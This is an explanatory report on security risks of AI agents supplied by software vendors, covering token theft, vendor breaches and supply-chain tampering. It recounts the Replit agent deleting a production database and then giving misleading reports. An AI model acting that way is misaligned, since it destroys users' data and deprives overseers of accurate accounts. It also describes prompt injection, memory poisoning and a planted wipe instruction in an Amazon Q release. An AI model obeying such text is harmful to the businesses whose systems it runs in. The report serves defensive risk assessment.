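# Security risks of AI agents bought from software vendors

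## What is a vendor-supplied AI agent, and what access does it get?

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with limited human direction. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text for a person to act on, an agent can send messages, change records or place orders itself. A vendor-supplied agent is one that an outside company designs and maintains, whether it is sold alone or as part of a larger product. Businesses use such agents to answer customers, monitor computer systems, reconcile invoices and deal with suppliers. These agents create a security risk because they work inside the buyer's systems with the buyer's authority, while another company maintains their code and strangers write much of what they read.

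Definitions differ on how much independence a program needs before it counts as an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 prominent products, set four requirements. A product had to do most of a task with little oversight, pursue a broad goal by breaking it into steps (in practice, making at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions), cope with vague requests, and change something outside the conversation. The last requirement matters most here, because software that can make changes can do harm beyond leaking data, such as placing a mistaken order for 10,000 valves.

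### The parts of an agent

An AI agent is built around a model, which takes in text and produces the next step. Instructions from the vendor and the buyer set the goal and the limits. Tools are functions the agent can call, such as a database search or an email program. Memory holds notes and reference data that carry over from one task to the next, and permissions determine which tools the agent can use on which data. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance issued in May 2026 by the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand), describes much the same parts. It also includes triggers, which are conditions, such as the arrival of an email, that start the agent working without a person prompting it.

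All of this reaches the model as text. In SupplyChainBrain's *Managing Vendor AI Agent Risk in the Supply Chain*, Deb Banerjee of the security company Anvilogic points out that instructions and data blend together in that text. Prompt injection exploits this by placing text in material the agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction.

### One routine task, step by step

Microsoft offers an agent in Dynamics 365, its business management software, that processes supplier emails about orders. Microsoft's *Procurement Agent overview (production-ready preview)* describes the steps. The agent monitors incoming supplier email and sorts messages about orders into confirmations and change requests. Suppose a supplier emails a pump manufacturer to say that 400 valves will arrive two weeks late. The agent classifies the email as a change request and identifies the delivery date as the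 field that changed. It then works out how the delay affects inventory, production schedules and customer deliveries, and labels the change "Has impact" or "No impact". A purchaser reviews the result and decides whether to accept the new date, go back to the supplier or cancel. If the purchaser accepts, the software updates the order.

If the valves will run out during the delay, an agent with ordering rights could draft a purchase order to a second supplier. *Agentic AI can help CPOs automate work, cut costs*, published by SAP, another large maker of business software, describes agents that track supply levels and order new stock automatically, with human review where needed. In the valve example, an outsider's email sets off a sequence that requires the agent to have permission to read a mailbox, query stock records and write to the order system.

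How much a person checks as the agent works depends on its configuration. Microsoft also describes the agent running automated tasks under user-defined rules. At Farmlands Cooperative, a New Zealand rural supplier, staff approve the changes that the agent summarises. According to Microsoft, the agent automates half of the cooperative's purchase-order email, which is forecast to save about 20 hours a week.

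### How vendor agents arrive

Many vendor-supplied agents come as a new feature of software the company already runs. In Microsoft's set-up guide *Explain the capabilities of the Supplier Communications Agent*, an administrator activates the agent by enabling features in an existing Dynamics 365 installation. The company may have vetted the underlying product years earlier, before it contained an agent.

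Other agents are bought separately, which at least gives someone a chance to ask questions. Of the 30 products in the Index, 13 are enterprise platforms on which customers assemble agents from ready-made parts, usually on a visual canvas.

An employee can also connect an agent without asking anyone. In a survey of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in revenue, 31% said unapproved AI tools were in use, according to Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026). ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* reports that the security company Salt surveyed more than 380 security and technology professionals, a third of whom had found an unauthorised or misconfigured MCP server in the past year. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for linking agents to tools and data.) That figure is probably higher than it would be for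 companies in general, because Salt sells products for this problem and its respondents work in the field. In official figures for mid-2026, 55% of British employees reported using AI for work or education, but only 35% of UK businesses with ten or more staff reported using it. ONS, the UK's statistics office, suggests that people adopting tools on their own may explain part of the gap.

### Who controls which link

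The product that a buyer sees comes from a chain of companies. The model provider trains or serves the language model, and the agent vendor adds instructions and software to it. Connectors, which are programs that link an agent to a data source or tool, may come from the vendor, another company or an open-source project. Some agents also accept skills, which are installable packages of instructions and code that add new abilities.

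| Link | Controls | Has little control over |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Training, updating and serving the model | What the agent can reach inside the buyer's systems |
| Agent vendor | Built-in instructions, the software that turns model output into actions, default safeguards | The model, unless the vendor trains its own; the buyer's settings |
| Connector maker | The code that carries requests and data | Which requests the agent sends |
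| Buyer | Permissions, triggers, approval steps, which data to share | The model, the vendor's code, the vendor's own suppliers |

The model provider and the connector maker are often fourth parties to the buyer, which means that they supply its vendor and usually have no contract with the buyer. An in-house agent, which a company designs and runs itself, usually depends on outside models and components too.

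Staufer and colleagues found that almost all the products in the Index rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so one provider's outage or safety regression can affect many vendors' customers at once. Nine of the 30 products let customers choose among providers, but customers may not be ready to switch. In a Tata Consultancy Services survey of more than 1,300 executives, 90% said that the ability to work with several providers mattered to their investment decisions, but only 7% had a company-wide plan for keeping operations going through a change of provider. The Russian trade outlet Sostav reported those results in *Только 10% компаний разрешают ИИ-агентам принимать решения без участия человека*.

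Breeze, an agent builder from the business software company HubSpot, is an example of divided control. HubSpot runs the platform and writes the templates, OpenAI supplies the only models Breeze supports, and the customer fills in the templates and chooses the triggers. Actions require approval by default, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without it. Staufer and colleagues call the result a joint product, in which HubSpot cannot anticipate every use and the customer cannot inspect the model's behaviour. As a result, no single company has all the information needed to explain why an agent misbehaved.

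### Tokens, privileges and the confused deputy

An agent gets into other systems with an access token, a digital credential that lets one program act in another on a user's or company's behalf without a password. Like a hotel key card, the token works for whoever holds it, within the limits its issuer set.

The rule for setting those limits is least privilege, which means that a user or program gets only the access its task requires. An agent that sorts supplier emails needs access to one mailbox and the list of open orders, but not to the payroll or the power to edit suppliers' bank details. The Five Eyes agencies give the example of a calendar bot that has access to everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking.

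Many organisations seem to fall well short of this rule. *Who owns AI agent access?* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. In the survey, 43% said their organisations run agents on shared or generic accounts, 31% said they let agents operate under a human user's identity, and 36% said they give agents their own identities (respondents could choose several answers). Most agreed that agents often receive more access than their tasks need. An agent on an employee's account can generally do whatever that employee can, and the log may record its actions under the employee's name.

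Excess access exposes an agent to an old kind of security failure called the confused deputy, in which someone who lacks authority tricks a trusted program into using its own. The Five Eyes agencies illustrate it with an invented company that gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts "to reduce friction". An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then uses carefully worded requests to get the agent to alter contracts and approve payments, which an ordinary user could not do. The logs look normal because they show only a trusted agent's actions. The agencies generally advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which plainly excludes procurement with payment rights.

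### The purchasing cycle

Company purchasing has six steps, and an agent can enter at any of them. Someone requests an item. A manager with budget authority approves the request. The purchasing department sends the supplier a purchase order, a formal order that can become binding before the company pays. The goods arrive and the warehouse records a receipt. The supplier sends an invoice, and the accounts department does a three-way match, checking that the order, receipt and invoice agree. Then the company sends payment to the bank account listed in the supplier master record, its stored entry for that supplier.

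Microsoft's agent works mainly between order and receipt. SAP describes one that works at the invoice stage. When a supplier emails to complain of late payment, the agent checks that the goods arrived, that the invoice qualifies and that nobody has paid it yet, then offers a purchasing professional a choice of actions. An agent that reorders stock by itself covers both the request and the order. Christoph Menne of the consultancy apsolut Group told SAP that customers in Europe are starting to let agents handle the whole process for low-value items. In a conventional purchasing department, different people handle these steps, so one person can catch another's error or fraud. An agent with access to several steps removes some of that separation unless the company rebuilds it.

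### How many companies run agents

Official statistics cover AI in general well but include little on agents. The ONS figure of 35% for June 2026 covers any AI technology. The figure for large language models, on which agents run, was 18%, and ONS publishes no separate count of agents. In the United States, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 18% of firms used AI in April 2026, and the firms' own answers implied a forecast of 22% by the autumn. Sourcing was among the business functions least likely to use it. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) comes closer to counting agents. It reports that 19.2% of businesses used AI, and 28.2% of those used "virtual agents or chat bots". That is about 5% of all businesses, but the category includes chatbots that converse without taking actions.

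One government survey asked about agents specifically. For *AI Adoption Research*, commissioned by the UK's technology ministry (DSIT), interviewers telephoned 3,500 businesses between February and May 2025. Some 16% used AI and 7% of those used agentic AI, or roughly one business in a hundred overall, according to the summary in Aktagon's *UK AI Adoption Research* (2026). The figures are now a year and a half old and the field changes quickly, so today's share is very likely higher.

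Surveys of larger companies give far higher figures. McKinsey's 2026 survey drew 1,719 responses, 36% from people at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that 12% of respondents were scaling up agents in IT and 3% in manufacturing. The Hackett Group, a consultancy whose research SAP cites, found 21% of companies using agentic AI in payables management, the highest rate it recorded in any area of procurement. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, only 15% reported having no agents in production. These results are compatible because the surveys sampled different groups. Agents remain rare among businesses as a whole, but large firms with IT security departments commonly have at least a few.

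None of the statistics offices publishes a count of firms that let agents act without approval, so the only figures come from commercial surveys, which ask different questions. In the survey of 3,600 decision-makers, 59% said that their conversational AI and virtual agents could act within defined rules without routine review, or finish whole processes with no human approval. These answers reflect what managers believe about their own teams, and the category again mixes agents with chatbots. The Tata survey measured broader autonomy and found that only 10% of organisations let agents make decisions across several business functions without human sign-off. *Agentic AI edges closer to everyday production use* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports a third survey, by the monitoring company Dynatrace, which found that people verify more than two thirds of agents' decisions, leaving up to a third unchecked.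 Together, the surveys suggest that large companies commonly let agents act unsupervised within set rules but rarely give them wide discretion.

### Compromised, corrupted and rogue agents

Banerjee's article warns of "a compromised, rogue or corrupted vendor agent". Defining each of the three adjectives separately helps, because each problem has a different remedy.

An agent is compromised when an attacker controls its credentials, code or current instructions. For example, an attacker might copy an agent's access token and use it to send purchase orders. In that case, the company would first cancel the token.

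A corrupted agent has had its stored memory, reference data or trained model altered, so that its later decisions are wrong. Banerjee imagines an outside partner feeding manipulated market data into an agent's memory, which leads the agent to recommend risky suppliers weeks later. Cancelling a token doesn't fix this, because someone still has to find and remove the false data. Prompt injection compromises an agent when hostile text steers its current task, and also corrupts the agent if it saves that text to memory.

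A rogue agent exceeds its authority with no attacker involved. The standard example is an incident at Replit, whose agent writes software for its users. Sotiropoulos (2026) recounts in *Agentic Security* that the agent ran a command that deleted a production database, then produced misleading reports about what had happened.

Official usage of "rogue" is broader. Sotiropoulos co-leads the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list of risks from OWASP, a software security non-profit. The list's rogue category includes both compromised and misaligned agents. The Five Eyes agencies write almost entirely about attacks, such as credential theft and supply chain tampering, under the heading "Rogue agents". They discuss agents that go wrong without being attacked under "behaviour risks".

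OWASP (2025) drew on more than 100 contributors for the list, which has become a common way to classify what can go wrong:

| Category | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1. Agent goal hijack | Hidden text in emails or documents turns the agent towards an attacker's aims |
| 2. Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses tools it legitimately holds in harmful ways |
| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | The agent acts on credentials or authority it should not have |
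| 4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A tampered or fake tool, model or connector changes its behaviour |
| 5. Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code |
| 6. Memory and context poisoning | False content in memory or reference data distorts later decisions |
| 7. Insecure inter-agent communication | Attackers forge, alter or replay messages between agents |
| 8. Cascading failures | One fault spreads through linked agents |
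| 9. Human-agent trust exploitation | People approve harmful actions because the agent's output looks authoritative |
| 10. Rogue agents | The agent departs from its purpose, through misalignment or compromise |

The categories overlap. An invoice with hidden text that leads an agent to delete records belongs under both goal hijack and tool misuse, and cascading failure describes how harm spreads more than how it starts. The evidence behind the categories is also uneven. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario announced the list in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, where they named a case for six of the ten categories and described them all as "lived experience". But EchoLeak, their example of goal hijack, was an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot documented by researchers at Aim Security, whereas the Replit deletion happened in ordinary use.

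## What happens when the vendor itself is breached?

A vendor whose agent works inside 500 companies usually stores access tokens for all 500. An administrator at each company approved the connection once, and the company's system issued a token that lets the agent reconnect without anyone logging in. A thief who copies the tokens can use them too, and each customer's system will treat the thief as the application the customer approved. Using a token also skips the second login check, such as a code sent to a phone, that stops many password thieves.

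All of this can happen while the agent works correctly. If someone stole the token of the pump manufacturer's ordering agent, they could use it to read the agent's mailbox while the agent went on sorting supplier emails as it should. The agent would count as compromised, but tests of its behaviour would find nothing wrong. The manufacturer's own defences wouldn't help much either, because the theft would take place in another company's systems.

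### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Drift is an AI chat product from the sales software company Salesloft. Businesses use it to answer website visitors, and many connect it to Salesforce, where they keep records of customers, sales and support requests. In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google investigators Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe how an attacker used Drift's tokens to enter businesses' Salesforce accounts from 8 August 2025 until at least 18 August.

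Their account starts after the tokens were stolen. Salesloft said the following month that an intruder had been in its GitHub account, where it kept source code, between March and June. The intruder then got into Drift's cloud environment and took the customers' tokens.

Inside each Salesforce account, the attacker counted the customer accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases, then exported them in bulk. The attacker then searched the exported data for passwords, keys to Amazon's cloud service (AWS) and tokens for the data storage service Snowflake. Larsen and colleagues judge that these credentials were the main target, since each could give access to another system. The attacker later deleted the export jobs, but the logs survived, so customers could still work out what had been taken.

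Google's analysts told reporters that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. The attacker did not have to break into any of them, because each had already given Drift access. A company whose token was in the store did not necessarily lose data, and Google's advisory contains no count of confirmed thefts.

On 20 August, twelve days after the first known theft, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled every active Drift token, including the refresh tokens that an application uses to obtain new ones. Salesforce also removed Drift from its app marketplace. Salesloft wrongly indicated at the time that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. On 28 August Google announced that the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift's email connection and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google now advised all Drift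 customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised, so customers that had checked only Salesforce had to check their other connections too.

### Vercel and Context.ai, April 2026

Unlike Salesloft's customers, Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other businesses, had no contract with the company through which attackers reached it. According to Forrester's analysis, *Not A Vendor, Still A Breach*, a Vercel employee signed up for Context.ai's AI Office Suite with a corporate Google account and clicked something equivalent to "Allow All", which gave the tool broad read access across Google Workspace. When attackers later breached Context.ai, they used that permission to reach Vercel's internal environment and data.

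How Context.ai itself was breached is much less certain. A blog post, *Vercel Confirms Security Incident Originating from Third-Party AI Tool Compromise*, traces the breach to February 2026, when a Context.ai employee reportedly ran a game script that contained password-stealing malware. The infection would then have come about two months before Vercel's security bulletin of 19 April. But the post is anonymous and misspells Context.ai's name, so it is weak evidence for the date.

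The effects of one employee's click reached the customers of Vercel's customers. AI Stats, a Vercel customer, replaced its internal secrets after the bulletin, according to its *Security Notice* (2026). By 21 April it had no evidence that anyone had accessed its users' data, but it still recommended that its customers replace their keys.

Forrester argues that companies should treat any outside application that can read their data as a third party, whether or not they pay for it. That seems right, since a purchasing review could not have caught a tool that nobody purchased. Forrester also argues that the attackers bypassed no controls, because someone had already approved the access. This is a little generous to Vercel. Google lets administrators restrict which outside applications employees can connect, so Vercel had a gap in its settings as well as in its vendor list.

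### Fireworks AI, October 2026

Fireworks AI runs open-weight language models (ones anyone may download and use) for other companies. Its more than 10,000 customers include Uber, the coding-tool company Cursor, and Notion, which makes software for shared notes and documents. Fireworks is a vendor to those three companies, but it is a fourth party to a business that uses Notion's AI assistant, and that business may never have heard of it.

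Fireworks had two incidents in October. On 6 October it found someone using its internal credentials. Its first bulletin covered only secrets that customers had stored for evaluation jobs, and Fireworks said it had no evidence of access to customers' models or datasets. TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* quotes a later update in which Fireworks said the incident also affected billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, datasets and incomplete models.

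The second incident began on 23 October at a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The next day an attacker went through that company to Fireworks' development machines and ran a program there that exposed more customer data. Fireworks says it detected this the same day. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* cites Bloomberg's reporting that the attacker reached tens of thousands of files.

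Uber, Notion and Cursor have each traced a loss to Fireworks, but the same intrusion may not have caused all three. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) compared the companies' published dates and found no statement confirming a single intrusion. Fireworks has not said how its credentials leaked.

#### Uber

Uber had set up a cloud storage area specifically for Fireworks' work. It held images of drivers' licences and the text extracted from them, including names, addresses and dates of birth. ITPro's *Thousands of driver's licenses exposed in Uber data breach* quotes Uber's filing with Iowa's attorney general, which dates the theft to 7 October. Uber had alerts on the storage area, but none went off because the thief used the vendor's valid credentials and its normal data connection.

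The theft happened a day after Fireworks discovered the intruder, while it was already responding. Fireworks told Uber on 9 October, and Uber cut the connection. The credentials opened none of Uber's other systems, which is what least privilege should achieve, but the one storage area they did open held a great deal of data. Uber notified 149,346 people, according to a filing in Oregon described in UA.News' *Uber reports data breach affecting nearly 150,000 drivers*.

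#### Notion

Notion used Fireworks to run open-weight models and to classify conversations for Insights, a feature that shows administrators how their teams use Notion's AI assistant. The attackers took Insights transcripts from fewer than 1% of workspaces.

Infobae's *Notion confirmó que conversaciones con su asistente de IA quedaron expuestas* (2026) reports that Notion learned of the breach in stages. On 2 November, Fireworks reported the theft of a small dataset, which at first looked like synthetic test data. Notion disconnected from Fireworks the next day and deleted everything it had on the platform. On 6 November, Fireworks warned that the attackers might have accessed real customer data, and on 8 November it confirmed that they had. Notion contacted affected customers on 9 November. According to a TechCrunch report relayed by UA.News' *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers’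 chats*, the theft happened in the second incident. If so, Notion deleted its data ten days after the attackers reached Fireworks' machines.

Most of the transcripts carried no author or workspace name, and they left out the results of the assistant's tools, but they included whatever people had typed. On 11 November Notion cancelled keys to its own service it had found in the stolen messages, and it told affected users to replace any other credentials they had entered. Notion says that Fireworks had promised by contract not to retain its data, but it has not explained why the transcripts were available to steal.

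#### Cursor

At Cursor, the attackers used what they stole to get further in. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* and TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato* both follow the company's own incident report:

1. Cursor had issued Fireworks a key to a read-only storage area that the two companies used to share data. An attacker obtained the key from Fireworks and copied the contents.
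2. The storage area held traces, which are step-by-step records of coding agents' sessions. Most dated from 2025 and came from users who had not turned on Cursor's Privacy Mode. Some contained credentials that nobody had removed.
3. With those credentials, the attacker entered online tools that Cursor used internally and took archived code, support data and further credentials that users had sent to the support team.
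4. Cursor's monitoring picked up the activity. The company cancelled the Fireworks key and replaced the credentials it knew about, but the attacker already held one that could publish to Cursor's marketplace for extensions, the add-ons that give its editor new features.
5. On 29 October the attacker used that credential to place tampered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the marketplace's cache.

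The original key gave only read access at Cursor, but the data it could read included credentials with broader permissions. Cursor says the credentials exposed in the traces affected fewer than 0.01% of its customers, but the exposure still led to an attack on up to 5,000 users.

The tampered extension was available for about 11 hours and tried to give the attacker lasting remote access to developers' computers. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) reports that it also sent back the names, but not the values, of up to 40 stored settings that looked like credentials. A bug in the attacker's code and a lack of administrator rights blocked the last step of the attack on most Mac and Windows machines. Uninstalling the extension does not remove any access it set up, so affected users have to clean their machines separately.

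Phorion, the security company that spotted the extension, located it on Open VSX, a public marketplace that Cursor draws on. Cursor later said that the attacker had placed the copies directly in Cursor's own cache, according to Rojas (2026) in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*, which also reports that the attack compromised neither Open VSX nor Anthropic's genuine extension. Cursor warned users on 30 October. It published its detailed report, which names Fireworks as the origin, on 13 November, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cursor : une clé volée chez Fireworks AI à l’origine d’une cyberattaque* (2026). Until then, users who read the warning had little reason to ask what else Fireworks held.

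### Stolen keys to the models

Agent vendors often hold another kind of credential, a key that lets an agent use a language model at the customer's expense. Using or reselling someone else's key is called LLMjacking. Fireworks believes its attackers were a criminal group engaged in LLMjacking.

OpenCode, which makes an open-source coding agent, ran a service called Console where teams could store their OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keys so that members could use the models without seeing the keys. On 16 October 2026 an intruder got into an old system that OpenCode was shutting down. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* reports that the keys of 1.4% of Console users may have leaked. Some users then reported charges of hundreds of dollars, and several reported more than $1,000, according to UA.News' *Incident at OpenCode Console affected 1.4% of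 users*, which cites TechCrunch. Anthropic and Google blocked the keys they considered compromised, and OpenAI returned credits to its customers. OpenCode blamed an attempt at distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Experts TechCrunch consulted doubted this because nobody has proved what the thieves wanted the answers for.

OpenCode was one of many. In *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms*, written for the cloud security company Wiz, Read and McCarthy (2026) counted nine AI developer platforms that had disclosed incidents in October. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that Wiz's count had reached 14 by early November, that the incidents shared no common flaw, and that there was too little evidence to blame one group.

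Wiz also followed two corporate keys that thieves had taken through one of these platforms. Someone tested each key with a single request within 30 minutes of the theft. For days afterwards, both keys had little traffic, apparently from a program checking that they still worked. On the fourth day, the first key was used for about 800,000 requests in 30 hours, and roughly 90% succeeded. After a week, the second key, which had tighter restrictions, was used for about 1.7 million requests in 13 hours, and more than a million succeeded. Together the two cases cost more than $100,000 at list prices.

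A vendor is unlikely to warn its customers within 30 minutes, but a warning after one or two days would have reached both of these companies when nearly all of the cost was still to come. Braintrust, an AI evaluation vendor, warned its customers that quickly after attackers got into a cloud account with access to their model keys in May 2026. SecurityWeek reports that it discovered the breach on 4 May and emailed customers on 5 May. Customers can stop the bills by cancelling a stolen key, but a warning is less useful when the stolen data can't be changed, as with the dates of birth of Uber's drivers.

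### Prompts copied on the way to the model

Every request an agent sends to a model contains the material the agent is working on. For a purchasing agent, that could be a supplier's email, a price list or the terms of a contract. The request may pass through several companies before it reaches the model.

The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes how the security company Dragos tested for prompt theft. Between July and November 2026, Dragos sent about two million prompts containing unique web links and credentials, then watched for anyone using them. Each link or credential could be found only in its prompt, so any use of it showed that someone had read the prompt. Dragos found that attackers had breached three companies that host models, the earliest in mid-July. None of the three knew until Dragos told them.

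In the largest of these breaches, the thief copied every bait request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October. The host had rejected some of these requests before any model ran, which suggests that the thief was copying traffic as it arrived. Dragos considers it almost certain that real customers' prompts were copied too. Some of the stolen requests carried a "Zero Data Retention" setting, which is supposed to mean that the host never stores the prompt. That setting does not prevent an intruder from copying the prompt as it arrives.

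OpenRouter, a service that distributes customers' requests among many hosts, removed the three companies and took 125 connections off its Zero Data Retention list. It says it was not breached itself.

Dragos found other leaks that required no break-in. One routing company quietly forwarded some of its traffic to a marketplace where individual sellers offered cheap access to models and logged what came through. An unnamed Chinese AI lab opened the secret links in more than half of the bait prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection or zero retention. The lab also opened links in prompts that Dragos sent to US companies that resell its models, so choosing an American host would not have kept a buyer's data away from the lab.

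### How the cases compare

| Vendor breached | What the vendor held | What it opened | Who noticed | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft (Drift) | Tokens for hundreds of customers | Salesforce records, a few mailboxes | Unclear; Google, Salesforce and Salesloft warned customers | 12 days from first known theft to cancelled tokens; 8 more to learn of the email thefts |
| Context.ai | One employee's broad permission | Vercel's internal environment and data | Unclear | Perhaps two months, on weak evidence |
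| Fireworks (Uber) | Credentials for one storage area | Driver's licence data | Fireworks | Two days from theft to warning |
| Fireworks (Notion) | Chat transcripts | Typed text, including some keys | Fireworks | 15 days from the second incident to confirmation, if that was the route |
| Fireworks (Cursor) | A read-only key to agent traces | Internal tools, then the extension marketplace | Cursor; Phorion spotted the extension | Extension up for about 11 hours; date of key theft unclear |
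| OpenCode | Customers' model keys | Paid use of AI models | OpenCode | One day to public confirmation |
| Three model hosts | Prompts in transit | Whatever the prompts contained | Dragos | Up to four months |

The buyer's own alarms seldom appear in the fourth column. Cursor is the exception, but its monitoring caught the attacker only after the theft of an important credential. The times are also hard to compare, because some are measured from the theft and others from a later event.

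### What agents add to an ordinary breach

Much of this could happen with any cloud software. *Trusted by Default* (Morrow, Johnstone and Read, 2026) describes an attack on customers of Qubole, a data-processing platform, between 14 and 26 October 2026. The attacker used credentials from a Qubole account to enter AWS environments that customers had set up to trust Qubole, then collected data and more credentials. This was the same route as in the Drift case, but no AI agent was involved. Drift's chat model played no part in the Salesforce thefts either, so a calendar tool with the same tokens would have been just as useful to the attacker.

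News about a breach also commonly arrives slowly and changes over time. Mixpanel, an analytics vendor that OpenAI used, became aware on 9 November 2025 that an attacker had breached its systems, and gave OpenAI the affected dataset on 25 November.

The Mixpanel case does show one difference, which is the kind of data the vendor held. OpenAI says the breach exposed limited profile and analytics information but no chats, passwords or keys. Fireworks held Notion users' conversations and Cursor's agent traces, which can reveal much more. People paste passwords into conversations with an agent, and a coding agent may read files that contain keys, so its trace can hold secrets that nobody meant to share. Ordinary software also collects such text, and the Drift attacker searched Salesforce records for passwords. But agents produce it with every task, and vendors have reasons to keep it, such as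 fixing errors, reporting on usage and training models.

The other difference is breadth of access. An analytics tool needs to know which pages people visit, while a purchasing agent needs the mailbox, the stock records and the order system. Vercel is the clearest example of broad access causing damage, and Uber's single storage area shows how much narrow access can limit it. These are few cases to generalize from, but the reasoning is simple, since anyone who steals an agent's token can do whatever the agent could.

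An intruder who controlled an ordering agent could place orders. None of the published accounts of these breaches describes an intruder placing orders or changing a supplier's bank details. The attackers mostly took data, credentials and computing time, which they can use or sell without waiting for a delivery. The tampered extension at Cursor is the only case here in which attackers changed something customers relied on.

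## Can an agent arrive already tampered with?

The tampered extension at Cursor reached users through a marketplace they already trusted. Tampering before delivery usually follows this pattern, in which an attacker changes a component once and normal software shipping and updates carry the change to every customer. An agent has at least five layers that someone could alter.

| Layer | Who could alter it | What the alteration can do | What would reveal it |
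|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's code and updates | The vendor's staff, or anyone with a credential that can change the code | Anything the agent has permission to do | Review of each change before release |
| Third-party packages | The package's maintainers, or anyone who takes over their accounts or build systems | Steal credentials and spread to other packages | New installation scripts, sudden growth in file size, unexplained network traffic |
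| Connectors | The connector's maker, or malware on the computer where the agent runs | Read the data passing through and feed the agent hidden instructions | Comparing the installed connectors with an approved list |
| Skills | Whoever publishes the skill | Direct the agent to misuse its own tools | Reading the instructions and running the skill in isolation |
| Model | The model provider, or anyone who supplies training data or retrains the model | Distort decisions, perhaps only in rare circumstances | Very little, unless a test happens to include those circumstances |

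Attackers have used the first four in practice. None of the incidents below involved an altered model.

### An update to Amazon's coding assistant

Amazon Q Developer is an AI assistant that helps programmers write code. In July 2025, an outsider got malicious code into an official release of its extension for Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), Amazon's build system had an access token with overly broad permissions for GitHub, where the extension's source code is public. The attacker used the token to add the code to the extension's repository, and Amazon's release process automatically included it in version 1.84.0.

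According to Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands*, the addition contained a plain-English instruction telling the assistant to return the computer to a near-factory state and delete files and cloud resources. The attacker relied on the assistant's ability to run commands. The change entered the code on 13 July and shipped on 17 July. Amazon discovered it on 23 July, after outside researchers had raised the alarm.

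As with the Cursor extension, an attacker's mistake limited the damage. According to Amazon, a syntax error (a mistake in how the code was written) stopped it from running, so nothing changed on customers' systems. Amazon cancelled the token, removed the code and released version 1.85.0.

A customer who had checked the update's source would have found that it really did come from Amazon. Outsiders could at least read the change in the public repository, but buyers of an agent with private source code depend on the vendor's own review.

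### Packages and the worms of 2026

Vendors write only part of their agents' code. Much of the rest comes in packages, which are ready-made code that developers download from public registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python). Packages often require other packages, so a vendor can install packages it didn't choose.

In 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP hid credential-stealing code in updates to widely used developer tools, according to the FBI's *Cyber Criminal Group TeamPCP* (2026). Two of the tools, Trivy and KICS, are security scanners, so some companies exposed themselves to the theft when they scanned their software for flaws.

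LiteLLM, another of the tools, matters more for agents. It connects applications to more than 100 model providers, according to eSecurity Planet's *TeamPCP Compromised LiteLLM in AI Supply Chain Attack*. Popular frameworks for building agents, including CrewAI and OpenHands, could install it automatically. The attackers first tampered with Trivy and used it to steal tokens from automated build systems, then used those tokens to publish malicious versions of LiteLLM. The security company SOCRadar says the malware ran whenever Python started, even if no program was using LiteLLM, and collected model keys along with cloud and database credentials.

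Estimates of the damage measure different things. Australian police, who charged two alleged TeamPCP members in August, estimate that the campaign compromised more than 1,000 organisations and exposed more than 500,000 credentials, according to The Record's *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*. CloudSEK's *FBI FLASH-20260702-01 Explained* (2026) estimates that more than 2,500 organisations were exposed, but does not claim that malicious code ran at all of them.

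TeamPCP also released Mini Shai-Hulud, a worm, which is malware that spreads by itself. Sonatype's *Mini Shai-Hulud npm Attack* describes how it spreads. When a developer installs an infected package, the worm searches the computer for credentials. If it finds one that can publish packages, it adds itself to every package that credential controls and publishes the infected versions. The cycle repeats when other developers install those versions.

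| Start of wave (2026) | First or best-known targets | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 29 April | Tools for building applications on SAP | 4 packages |
| 11 May | TanStack, a set of web development tools | 373 malicious versions of 169 npm packages by the end of the day |
| 19 May | AntV, a set of charting tools | 639 malicious versions of 323 packages in about an hour |
| 1 June (Miasma) | Red Hat, a business software company | At least 89 packages by 5 June |
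| 4 August | Keyv and Cacheable, which store data for applications | 2,225 malicious versions of more than 1,300 packages |

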